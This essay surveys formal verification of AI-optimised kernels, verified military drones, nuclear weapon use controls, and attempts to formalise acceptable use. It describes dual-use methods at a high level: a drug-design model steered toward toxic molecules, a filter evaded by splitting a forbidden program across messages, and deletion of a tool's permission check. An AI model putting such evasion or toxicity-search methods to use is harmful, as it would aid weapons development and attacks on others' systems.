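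The multiplication identity has a strict proof. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that TPU designers checked the circuit. Chip designers routinely use automatic provers, so a formal proof of the circuit is likely, but Google DeepMind did not announce one. For the Gemini kernel, AlphaEvolve found a faster way to split a large multiplication into smaller ones. Any correct split gives the same answer apart from rounding, so the improvement was in speed, which was measured, not proved.

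### Why a 23 per cent gain became 1 per cent

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If the part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the new total is:

1 − p + p/s

If a kernel takes up a share p of training time and runs s times as fast after optimization, the saving is p × (1 − 1/s). For the Gemini kernel, s is 1.23 and the saving is 0.01, so p = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23), or about 5.3 per cent. If "23 per cent" meant that the kernel took 23 per cent less time, p would be about 4.3 per cent. Google DeepMind rounded the 1 per cent, so the true share could be from about 2 to 8 per cent.

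The kernel used to take about 5.3 days of a 100-day training run and now takes about 4.3. The rest of the run is unchanged, so even if the kernel took no time, the run would still last about 94.7 days.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. By the same formula, the changes must have affected parts of the program that took up at least half of its running time. Klarna also reported a better model, so the new program did not compute the same thing as the old one and could not have been proved equivalent to it. Google DeepMind reports that one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs went into its next generation of TPUs.

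Large speedups for single kernels should also be interpreted with care. Axon's best result was a kernel 19 times as fast as the one from Amazon's compiler, at one of 27 sizes of a single task. The speedup was 5.6 times at one other size and at most 22 per cent at the remaining 25.

### A proved saving that may save nothing

The discrete Fourier transform converts n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies in it. Since 1965 programs have used the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about n log n operations. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that needs very slightly fewer. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) says it beats the FFT only "in some VERY theoretical sense". A related paper also got below n log n for multiplying whole numbers. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) notes that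 most experts had believed n log n to be the best possible for that problem.

On 24 November OpenAI proved that a linear circuit, the usual theoretical model, can compute the Fourier transform of n values with about n × √(log n) gates, and that no linear circuit can do it with substantially fewer. Each gate takes two values already available in the circuit and outputs a weighted sum of them, such as 3a − 2b. Both proofs are in Lean. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt them on an Apple computer in about four hours and found no gaps. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the theorem to a wrong value, the check failed, as it should.

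For a million samples, log n (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method could reduce the gate count by a factor of at most about 4.5, assuming the two methods have equal constant factors. If the new method needs c × n × √(log n) gates and the FFT needs n log n, the new one uses fewer gates only when √(log n) is greater than c. With c equal to 5, that requires more than 2^25 samples, or about 34 million. With c equal to 10, it requires more than 2^100, which is more than any computer could store. OpenAI gave no value for c. The model also doesn't count moving data or reading memory, which, as Maier notes, take most of the time in a real FFT.

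OpenAI also found the limit for matrix multiplication, which matters more to AI. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n³ steps. In October OpenAI proved that about n^(9/4) steps are enough, and in November that no method can achieve a smaller exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had expected this kind of result to be nearly as hard to prove as P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that part of the proof is machine-checked.

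At n = 4,096, n³ is 512 times n^(9/4), but a large constant factor could cancel that advantage. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, considers most of AI's recent algorithms "galactic", meaning that their constants are too large for them to be useful at any practical size. The improved Gemini kernel, by contrast, saved time on real chips. It came from dividing the work better, which doesn't necessarily reduce the number of arithmetic operations.

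### The same certificate for every model

The equation for scaling rows, like the secrecy theorem for encryption, has no term for who uses it or why. A hospital that trains a model to find tumours and an army that trains one to choose targets can use the same kernel with the same certificate. Proving a rule for tensors of every size, as TensorRight does, extends it to more models of both kinds. The tools for finding optimizations are also spreading. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in July, in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, that any Google Cloud customer could use the system. Any restriction on what an optimization is used for has to come from outside the proof, for example from chips that check what they run.

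Equivalence proofs protect people who train models from faulty kernels, which matters now that AI writes so many of them. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) uses AI agents to prove in Lean that a kernel matches a reference program in exact arithmetic. People review the model of the chip and the reference program once and don't have to read each kernel. LARK verified nine of ten kernels from widely used open-source software and found a bug in the tenth, where two threads could use the same memory cell in an unpredictable order.

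LARK's certificate covers only the result in the output area, and its model of memory has no boundaries, so a kernel that computes the right product but also overwrites another program's memory could pass. Browne and colleagues run a separate memory check meant to catch this.

### Less time for safety work

People need time to learn how to control powerful AI and to agree on rules for it. Cheaper training lets developers reach any given level of ability sooner, which leaves less time for that work. AI can also speed up its own development. For example, AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, shortened the training of Gemini.

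Optimizing one kernel speeds up AI development very little, saving one day in a hundred, and nobody can make the same improvement twice. But small gains add up. Browne and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure that its software changes improved training on a GPT-3 benchmark by 27 per cent in a year, using the same 512 chips. About 24 separate savings of 1 per cent would have the same effect.

Amdahl's law also applies to AI development as a whole, which needs data, chips, electricity and people's decisions as well as fast software. If training runs take up a third of a project's schedule, making them 27 per cent faster shortens the project by about 7 per cent. This is a good reason to doubt that faster kernels alone will bring powerful AI much sooner, but the argument is less reassuring if developers keep the schedule and use the time saved to train a larger model.

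The effect on engineers' time may be greater than the effect on computing. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had cut the work of optimizing a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. In 2026 it reported that the system had found better rules for managing a cache, a chip's fast temporary memory, in two days, compared with months for earlier efforts. Both reports are the company's accounts of its own product, and they concern tasks that a program can score, unlike choosing which research to pursue. Machine-checked equivalence helps to automate such tasks because engineers can install a new kernel without reading it.

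Safety researchers also train models and run experiments, so faster software helps them too. Google DeepMind lists "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" among AlphaEvolve's uses, without details. Whether safety work keeps pace with AI development depends on how much of each computers can speed up. Suppose a new AI system and its safety measures would each take twelve months, but four months of the safety work are studies with human volunteers. If everything else becomes twice as fast, the system will be ready in six months and its safety measures in eight.

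## Weapon systems and weapon-relevant designs

A verified kernel can make it cheaper for an army to train a model that chooses targets. The US military has put verified software into vehicles to stop attackers from taking control of them.

### DARPA's hacking tests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to see whether formal methods could keep hackers out of vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work on an open-source quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry up to two pilots. A Red Team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles at the start of the programme and again as the work progressed.

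The programme assumed that attackers knew everything about an aircraft, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. It also assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Under these assumptions, the Red Team easily took over the original quadcopter. They connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

Engineers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA (2025). They proved that the new software has these properties:

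- It never reads or writes memory that it should not, which rules out a large class of exploits.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- It eventually acts on every well-formed message with valid credentials that reaches the aircraft.

An enemy can still jam the radio, because the last property applies only to messages that arrive.

Designers can rarely replace all the software in a real vehicle, so in the second phase the engineers added a camera program that ran on ordinary, unverified Linux. It shared a computer with the verified code that communicated with the ground station, and the verified kernel seL4 isolated the two from each other. Isolating the unverified program took far less work than verifying it would have. The kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, but its proof runs to about 480,000 lines and took eleven person-years.

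| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | Source code, documents and six weeks | Serious flaws in every vehicle, and control of the quadcopter in flight |
| After phase 1 | The same | No way into the quadcopter |
| After phase 2 | The same, plus administrator rights over the Linux side of the computer | Camera program destroyed, flight unaffected |
| After phase 3 | Malware that a maintenance worker or a camera supplier had planted | Helicopter stayed inside its permitted zone |

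DARPA reports that the Red Team also attacked Little Bird while it was flying with two test pilots aboard. The attack failed, and the pilots could not tell the verified software from the original by the helicopter's handling. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a comparison in which hackers entered an unprotected quadcopter through a flaw in its camera, replaced its encryption keys and flew it to their own base. The version with verified software withstood them.

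The proofs hold for every possible message but cover only part of the software. The Red Team could try anything on the whole system but had only weeks to do it. Neither the proofs nor the attacks covered faulty chips. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* therefore overstates the result when it concludes that HACMS "proved unequivocally" that the aircraft could be protected. The paper also reports that the Army has applied formal methods to a light off-road vehicle.

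### Safe from hijackers

A drone that nobody can hijack is safer for its operator and for bystanders whom a hijacker might have harmed, but not for the people its operator sends it to attack. If the operator of an armed drone orders it to bomb a hospital, the order is well formed and has valid credentials, so a proof like the one for the quadcopter guarantees that the drone will act on it. Before the engineers fixed the software, the hospital's defenders might have been able to take control of the drone. The proof rules that out, much as a secrecy proof rules out a ransomware victim recovering files without the key.

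HACMS came closest to a rule about how the aircraft could be used in its third phase, when engineers added a verified geofence. This monitor overrides the rest of the software to keep the aircraft inside a defined area, even if other parts of the system are faulty or hostile. But someone has to draw the boundary, and the same monitor that protects people living near a practice range can also keep a drone over a besieged town.

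*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who warns against expecting "strong guarantees that drones will never harm people". Such a guarantee would be very hard to prove for a delivery drone, and it would be false for an armed drone that works as intended.

### The always/never rule

Nuclear weapons have a much older specification, and it does mention who may use them. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule. It has two halves:

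- Always: if the President has authorised the weapon's use, it works as designed.
- Never: if the President has not authorised its use, it does not detonate.

The "always" and "never" requirements are each easy to meet alone but hard to meet together, because each added lock is another part that can fail when the weapon is supposed to work. A lump of lead meets the "never" requirement, just as a routine that returns an empty list meets a requirement that its output be in ascending order.

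The department therefore treats reliability, which concerns what must work, separately from safety, which concerns how things fail. For safety, it requires that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash or a fire. For a hypothetical stockpile of 5,000 weapons, the first limit implies a total chance of at most about five in a million over their lifetimes. But these limits apply only until the weapon receives the signals that enable it, so they don't cover someone sending those signals without permission.

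Inside the weapon, a barrier isolates the parts needed for detonation from outside electricity. Switches called stronglinks let current through only when they receive a particular pattern of pulses, chosen so that lightning or static is extremely unlikely to reproduce it. A person has to supply one of the patterns, because the weapon does not store it. Another component, the weaklink, has to work for the weapon to detonate, and engineers design it to fail in a fire or crash before the barrier and the stronglinks do. The weapon then can no longer meet the "always" half of the rule, so the design gives up reliability for safety in a severe accident.

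### A code that stands for an order

Stronglinks and weaklinks mainly guard against accidents. To prevent unauthorized use, many American nuclear weapons also have a permissive action link, which blocks arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code.

The device cannot detect whether the President has given an order. It detects a code, much as the zoo's turnstile detects coins and pushes but not visitors. The "never" half of the rule then depends on a piece of domain knowledge:

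Only people whom the President has authorised have the code.

The lock does not ensure this, so the department screens everyone who works with the weapons and requires at least two cleared, knowledgeable people to be present whenever anyone has access to one. Some weapons also damage their own critical parts if they detect tampering.

These arrangements are under the most strain during a war. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the American system focuses on preventing use before the President has authorised any. It argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, because no command system can combine tight control with the flexibility needed in war.

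### Authorised use and acceptable use

A use is authorised if the person named in the rules has ordered it, and acceptable if people have good reason to permit it. The two often coincide, but the always/never rule covers only authorisation, and in the United States only the President has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons.

If a President orders a strike on a city for no military reason, the order is still authorised, so the crew receives the code, the permissive action link opens and the weapon should detonate. A failure to detonate would violate the "always" half of the rule. The department's term "use control" covers measures that allow authorised use and prevent deliberate unauthorised use, but it has no category for authorised use that is wrong.

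Any check on such an order comes from people, such as officers who refuse to carry out an unlawful command. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a report on the President's launch authority, discusses the danger of ambiguity about legality and how fragile the norms involved are. To replace human judgment here, a lock would need the rules of war written as formal constraints, as well as facts about the target that no lock has.

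### Proofs about nuclear controls

Proof is better suited to the half of the rule that concerns accidents and faults. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2023), a US weapons laboratory, argues that testing and simulation are enough for problems such as aerodynamics and heat transfer but cannot guarantee always/never requirements in digital systems. A single wrong bit can completely change what a chip does, whereas a small change in temperature usually has a small effect on a metal part.

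*Dishwashers of Armageddon* (Armstrong, Evans and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, compares the control systems in nuclear weapons to a dishwasher's. The weapon controls are simple, but they have to meet many complicated requirements, and failing to meet them could have very serious consequences. This combination makes them good candidates for formal verification.

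A dishwasher can illustrate the method. Suppose it must never spray while the door is open. The engineers draw a statechart, a diagram of the machine's states and the permitted moves between them, and prove the requirement for a simple version with only the states "idle" and "washing". Then they add detail, for example by splitting "washing" into filling, heating and spraying. At each step they prove that the detailed machine does nothing the simpler one could not do, so it also never sprays with the door open.

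The same reasoning covers accidents, such as a fire that damages the door sensor so that it sends random readings. The engineers model this by letting the sensor report anything at any time. If a separate mechanical switch cuts the power to the spray whenever the door opens, the proof still succeeds, and it covers every way the sensor could fail. The requirement that the machine always finish the wash no longer holds, because a broken sensor may report an open door forever. Armstrong and colleagues therefore use a separate set of fail-safe requirements for accidents.

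Sandia's partners in this research include the UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment and France's atomic energy commission. The slides do not name a deployed weapon whose controls have been through the process. *Demonstration of Model-Based Design for Digital Controller Using Formal Methods*, by Mayo, Morris Wright and colleagues, illustrates a similar workflow with example models and code.

Sandia National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) describes existing tools as inadequate, slow, costly and rarely able to handle complex devices. It sets out a seven-year, 45-million-dollar programme covering nuclear deterrence, hypersonic systems, satellites and critical infrastructure. The programme focuses on making sure that controllers function, which is the "always" half of the always/never rule. One of its goals is a completely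 assured controller, which Sandia assumes is impossible but intends to attempt. AI has since made proofs much cheaper to produce, but cheaper proofs do not help with a corrupted compiler or a manufacturing defect, both of which Sandia lists as threats.

### What "verified" means for a molecule

When chemists call a computer-designed molecule verified, they often mean only that a model predicts it will have some property. A machine can prove the model's output by running the model, but nobody can prove what the molecule will do inside a person.

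A proof about a program can be exact because the program's text completely determines what it does on an idealised processor. No comparable description of the human body exists. A molecule may affect many kinds of protein, and bodies differ in age, health and genes. Models of these effects are statistical summaries of past measurements, and nobody has proved a limit on their errors for molecules unlike those already measured. Ammann's test for viruses avoids the problem by checking for entry into a cell, which every infection requires. A poison can act by many routes, so ruling out one would not show that a molecule is harmless.

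Other physical designs have the same gap. Dickson points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its onboard software, not the landing itself.

Prediction errors matter more when the property sought is rare. Suppose one molecule in a thousand has a property that a drug company wants. The company's model recognises 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Among a million candidates, the model correctly flags 900 molecules and wrongly flags 9,990, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged molecules have the property. The company has to make and test them to find out which.

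### A definition of harm as a search target

Predictions can still help someone who wants to cause harm. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, used software that invented new molecules and scored them with predictive models, rewarding predicted useful medical effects and penalising predicted toxicity. When the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company how people might misuse such technology, its researchers changed the toxicity penalty to a reward.

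In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model predicted that many of the new ones would be more toxic than those already known. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues published the result in 2022 and withheld details of the approach. They did not make or test any of the molecules.

Let T(x) be the toxicity that a model predicts for a molecule x, and let t be the highest acceptable level. A drug designer searches for molecules that satisfy this condition:

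T(x) ≤ t

Anyone who wants to do harm can reverse the defender's condition, as with Dullien's exploits, and search for molecules that violate it. The evidence is much weaker for a molecule, because T(x) is only a prediction, whereas running an exploit shows whether it works. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, notes that the experiment showed how easily a drug-design system can be redirected and how much the redirected search produces, but not that the molecules were toxic.

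A graded score guides a search much better than a yes or no. Someone who guesses a four-digit PIN and learns only whether each guess is right may need 10,000 attempts. If the lock also showed how many digits were in the right place, 40 would be enough. A service that screens DNA orders can therefore reveal less by answering only yes or no. Drug companies need a graded toxicity score because they have to choose the least toxic of many promising molecules. A more accurate score makes medicines safer, but it also makes a search for the most toxic molecules more dangerous.

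One response is to control access. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues proposed vetting users before they can reach sensitive models or data, and offering the models through an online service. Ekins added that such a service could limit how many molecules each user generates. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers withholding some of the data used to train such models. These measures work only while the sensitive parts stay private, but anyone could already download software similar to the company's generator.

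Publishing the experiment was also a dual-use decision. Ekins writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Swiss government laboratory behind the conference approved the paper before the team submitted it, and that the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more material than the team already had. The paper led to briefings with governments and arms-control bodies. Ekins still asks whether the team should have done the work at all.

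### Evidence since 2022

Biological AI models have improved since the experiment. The 2026 paper *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that they increasingly predict results that once required laboratory and animal experiments. It also warns that models that help design protective antibodies could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

Specialists who doubted the practical danger in 2022 and 2024 mostly pointed to the difficulty of the chemistry and engineering. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, a 2024 article, a specialist named Kosal describes a huge gap between predicting a structure and being able to make the substance and measure its properties. Handling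 it safely and turning it into a weapon takes further expertise and materials. Better predictions reduce the number of failed experiments, but the experiments still require a laboratory. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons project.

The OPCW, the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, had a group of experts study AI. Its *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents AI as a significant opportunity with manageable risks, as long as it supports human experts and does not replace them.

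### Harms that are already public

In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) respond to the drug-design experiment by pointing out that chemists already know how to make traditional chemical weapons. Some of that knowledge is published, so an old weapon would be easier to make than a new one. They nonetheless call the experiment a wake-up call. They also note that people once feared 3D printing would let weapon makers get around export controls, but that by 2022 it had not developed that way.

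A list of new candidate chemical weapons adds little to what someone satisfied with an old weapon could already find. It may be more useful to a government with good laboratories that wants something its enemies do not recognise. The treaty against chemical weapons bans any toxic chemical used as a weapon, including those not yet invented. But inspectors also work from lists of particular chemicals and chemical families, and a new molecule from outside those families would not be on them.

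The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as prevention and protection. A vaccine laboratory may therefore lawfully keep a sample that would be illegal in a weapons programme. An inspector has to find out why the owner has the sample, because analysing it cannot reveal its purpose.

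## Ways to write acceptable use into a specification

Any rule about acceptable use depends on facts outside the artifact, such as why a laboratory keeps a sample or who holds an encryption key. A use condition is a formal rule about who may use an artifact, on what, or for what purpose. It can forbid particular outputs, require authorisation, restrict the purpose, forbid harm, or encode legal rules, and a computer needs different facts to check each one.

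A security-testing tool is a good test case. It searches a computer for flaws and tries to exploit them so that the owner can repair them before a criminal finds them. A criminal can use the same tool to break in, and the tool may send exactly the same data in both cases.

### Forbidden outputs

The simplest condition uses a list B of outputs that the artifact a must never produce:

For every input x, a(x) is not in B.

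The check needs only the output and the list. For the testing tool, B could contain programs that delete or encrypt the target's files.

A list of forbidden programs misses any program not on it. Many attack programs contain filler bytes whose values make no difference. A program with ten of them has 256^10, or 2^80, working variants, and listing one variant does not block the others. The lists that chemical weapons inspectors use have a similar gap for new molecules. A specification could instead forbid every program with a certain property, such as encrypting files, but the checker would then have to work out what an arbitrary program does, and no method can do that in every case.

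A tool can also evade the list by splitting a forbidden program F across two messages. It sends the target a random key, then F encrypted with that key as a one-time pad. Each message on its own is random noise, so a checker that examines one message at a time approves both. The target then combines them to recover F.

The list can also block legitimate work. A hospital that wants to know whether it could recover from ransomware may ask a tester to encrypt the files on a spare machine, which the list forbids.

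### Authorisation

An authorisation condition covers who has approved a use, on what, and when. For the testing tool, it could read:

For every host h and time t, if the tool sends data to h at time t, then the tool holds a permission that names h, covers t, and carries a valid signature from the key registered to h's owner.

Programmers can prove that a tool sends data only to permitted hosts (computers on a network) if they send all its traffic through one routine that checks permission first. They must show that no other part of the program can reach the network and that the routine sends nothing when the check fails. The condition holds at the start, when the tool has sent nothing. Each later step either sends nothing or sends data to a host whose permission the routine has just checked, so the condition holds throughout a run of any length.

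The tool needs the owner's signed permission, a clock and a register of owners' keys. The theorem protects other people's computers only if the register is accurate, the clock is right and nobody has stolen an owner's key. An internet address may also have passed to a different customer since the owner signed.

A genuine signature may still come from someone with no right to give permission, such as a manager who approves an attack on a server that the company only rents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in the protocols that connect AI agents to other software. Those protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the authority. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified person or organisation, with software that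 evaluates the agent's contracts and the current law before each act.

A signed permission doesn't prove that the owner's reasons are good. Suppose a criminal buys the same model of firewall that a bank uses, signs a permission for it and runs the tool. The tool meets its specification, because every message goes to a host whose owner has agreed. The criminal learns which attack works and then uses other software to attack the bank. Like the always/never rule for nuclear weapons, the condition covers whether the right person gave the order, not whether the order was acceptable.

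The theorem also no longer applies once a recipient edits the tool, because a certificate covers only one exact program. Deleting the permission check may take a change to a single line. Losing the certificate doesn't prevent misuse, since the person running the edited tool does not want one and the victim has no chance to ask for it. The check is much harder to remove if the tool runs only on its maker's servers.

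### Purpose

Privacy rules often restrict the purposes for which data may be used. American hospital staff, for example, may use a patient's record for treatment or billing but not out of curiosity. According to *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), most computer systems treat a purpose as a label with no defined meaning. In such a system, a user can meet the restriction by selecting "security testing" from a menu.

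Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, define purpose through planning. An action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. To make this precise, they describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. It has these parts:

- the states the situation can be in, and the actions available;
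- the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state;
- a reward r(q, a), which measures how well action a in state q serves the purpose;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A plan assigns an action to every state. It is optimal for the purpose if no other plan has a higher expected total reward. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude redundant plans, in which the person could leave out an action and do just as well. An action fits a purpose if it is part of an optimal, non-redundant plan for that purpose.

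In one example, a hospital doctor takes an X-ray and sends it to a private practice that the doctor owns. Nine times out of ten, the X-ray is clear enough for a diagnosis. Otherwise, only the practice's special test can provide one, and it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12, which is multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, diagnosing one step after the X-ray is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, while sending a clear X-ray to the practice first delays the diagnosis by another step and reduces its value to 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. A doctor who plans only for treatment would never send a clear X-ray, so an auditor who finds that the doctor sent one has proved a violation.

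If the X-ray was unclear, a doctor would send it to the practice whether they cared only about treatment or only about the practice's fee, so nobody can tell from the hospital's records which purpose the doctor had. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it practically impossible to prove that someone acted only for a permitted purpose. They can, however, prove that someone did not act only for a particular purpose. For example, if no plan for profit would have produced the doctor's behaviour, the doctor did not act for profit alone.

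The auditor needs a model of the doctor's options and a detailed log. If the log records that the doctor sent the X-ray but not whether it was clear, the auditor cannot rule out that even a needless referral was for treatment. The method works best after the event, when the log is complete.

A tester using the testing tool can show that a flaw exposes patients' records by reading just one. Copying all 50,000 is unnecessary, so an auditor can conclude that the copying was not for testing. But a tester who reads one record and reports the flaw behaves just like someone who also plans to exploit it elsewhere.

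Tschantz and colleagues find cases like this somewhat reassuring, because a person whose behaviour fits the permitted purpose is at least doing the right things. That is reasonable for an X-ray, since the patient gets the diagnosis whatever the motive, but less so for an exploit, because the tester learns something that can be used on other people's computers.

### Harm

A condition that forbids harm would avoid the need to establish anyone's motives, but it needs a definition of harm. The obvious definition, that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, fails. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a counterexample in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that it mistakes for a rebel base. The real rebels were about to kill everyone in the camp anyway, so the refugees would have been no better off without the bombing, and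 by this definition the drone did not harm them.

Beckers and colleagues replace this comparison with a fuller account of causation and add a default, the level of well-being that the person's actual outcome must fall below. They give each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the person. An action harms someone if both of these conditions are true:

- The utility of the actual outcome is lower than the default.
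- Taking this action instead of some alternative caused the actual outcome instead of a better one.

The test for causation allows some actual facts to be held fixed, such as the rebels not killing the refugees. With that fixed and the bombing removed, the refugees survive, so the bombing caused their deaths and harmed them.

Changing only the default utility can change whether an action counts as harm. Suppose a diner does not tip a waiter, whose utility is 1 with a tip and 0.5 without. Not tipping causes the worse outcome in any country. In the United States, where waiters count on tips, a reasonable default is 1, so the diner harms the waiter by leaving them with 0.5. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the default is 0.5, and the diner does no harm.

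Whether the testing tool does harm also depends on the default. Suppose a test takes a hospital's booking system offline for an hour. Let the hospital's utility be 1 for a day without interruption and 0.8 for a day with an hour's outage. With a default of 1, the test harmed the hospital. If the hospital regularly shuts the system down for an hour's maintenance, 0.8 may be a fairer default, and then the test did no harm. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing a default. They regard the flexibility as an advantage, because it shows exactly where people disagree.

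Whether an act counts as harm also depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. In another of their examples, an autonomous car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. By their definition the car harmed Bob, but not "strictly", because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the modeller includes an alert among the car's options and Bob is right, the car strictly harmed him.

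*Counterfactual harm* (2022) objects that a modeller may only be able to choose the default by picking whichever one gives the desired verdict, and describes a case in which every default gives a counterintuitive result. Suppose, for example, that a friend gives Alice 100 pounds and a thief takes 100 pounds from her, so she ends up where she started. The theft counts as harm only if the default is above her starting point. But if the friend had kept the money, the same default would imply that the friend had harmed her, as though she had a right to the gift.

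A checker that applied this definition before each run of the testing tool would need information about what would happen with and without the test, how good each outcome would be for everyone affected, and what each person could fairly expect. That information would also have to cover events after the run, because the criminal who attacks his own firewall does no harm until later, when he uses other software against the bank.

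### The law of war

Legal rules are already in writing, and many of them are prohibitions, so they look like natural candidates for formal constraints. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype for lethal robots in 2009, which they called an "ethical governor". It reviews each lethal action that the robot's other software proposes, and it works as follows:

1. It turns data from sensors and maps into logical statements, such as "the system has identified the target" and "the target is near a cultural landmark".
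2. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. If no prohibition applies, it checks that the mission's rules require the robot to attack this target, and otherwise blocks the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for one that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If the expected harm is too high for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

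In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery is a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a position from which a bomb would damage neither building, and allows the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, describes the governor as one of four designs. Another limits the robot from the start to actions the rules permit, so it has no unethical actions to review.

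This method suits prohibitions with clear boundaries, such as a protected hospital's location or a mission's area and time limit. The rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, is harder to specify because it depends on correct identification. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that a robot classifies each situation correctly. Arkin's governor compares the certainty of an identification with a threshold, but his group assumed the robot could measure that certainty accurately.

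Proportionality is the hardest to formalise, even if the robot perceives everything correctly. The rule, quoted in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It gives no unit for military advantage and no ratio for weighing it against civilian lives. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models' knowledge of military law, contains a question about a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer repeats that the harm must not be excessive and that the attackers must take feasible precautions, but does not settle whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

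Arkin's group used a table that rated the target's importance from 1 to 5 and the expected collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. The robot's governor accepted low damage for a target of importance 2 and high damage for a target of importance 5. The group described these values as purely hypothetical. A programmer could prove that a robot obeys the table, but this would show that the robot obeys the law only if the table matched the law. No court or treaty has issued such a table.

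*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concluded that no known ethical governor could infer whether a response was proportional. Language models have since become much better at weighing the facts of a case. This may improve the judgments, but they still can't be formally proved, because "excessive" still has no formal definition that a proof checker could use. *Warfare* (2026) reports that it is still disputed whether machines can, now or in the future, satisfy the rules on necessity, distinction and proportionality.

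These duties also apply only to people, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* points out. A theorem about a robot cannot show that the commander who sent it did the weighing the law requires.

An army could also use the testing tool to attack an enemy's computers. Its programmers could prove that the tool never sends anything to a listed hospital. But if an enemy server handles both military messages and a city's water supply, whether the army may attack it depends on proportionality, and the programmers would have no property to prove until someone decided how much disruption was too much.

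### Levels of safety specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications by how much safety each type would provide if it worked. The right-hand column of this table applies their levels to the testing tool.

| Level | Type of specification | Example for the testing tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone can attack any host |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuitions | A panel reviews each test |
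| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | "Test responsibly", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Limited properties, written by hand in a formal language | The tool sends data only to hosts with a signed permission |
| 4 | Logic combined with neural networks that recognise human concepts | The tool never attacks a medical device, and a neural network decides what counts as one |
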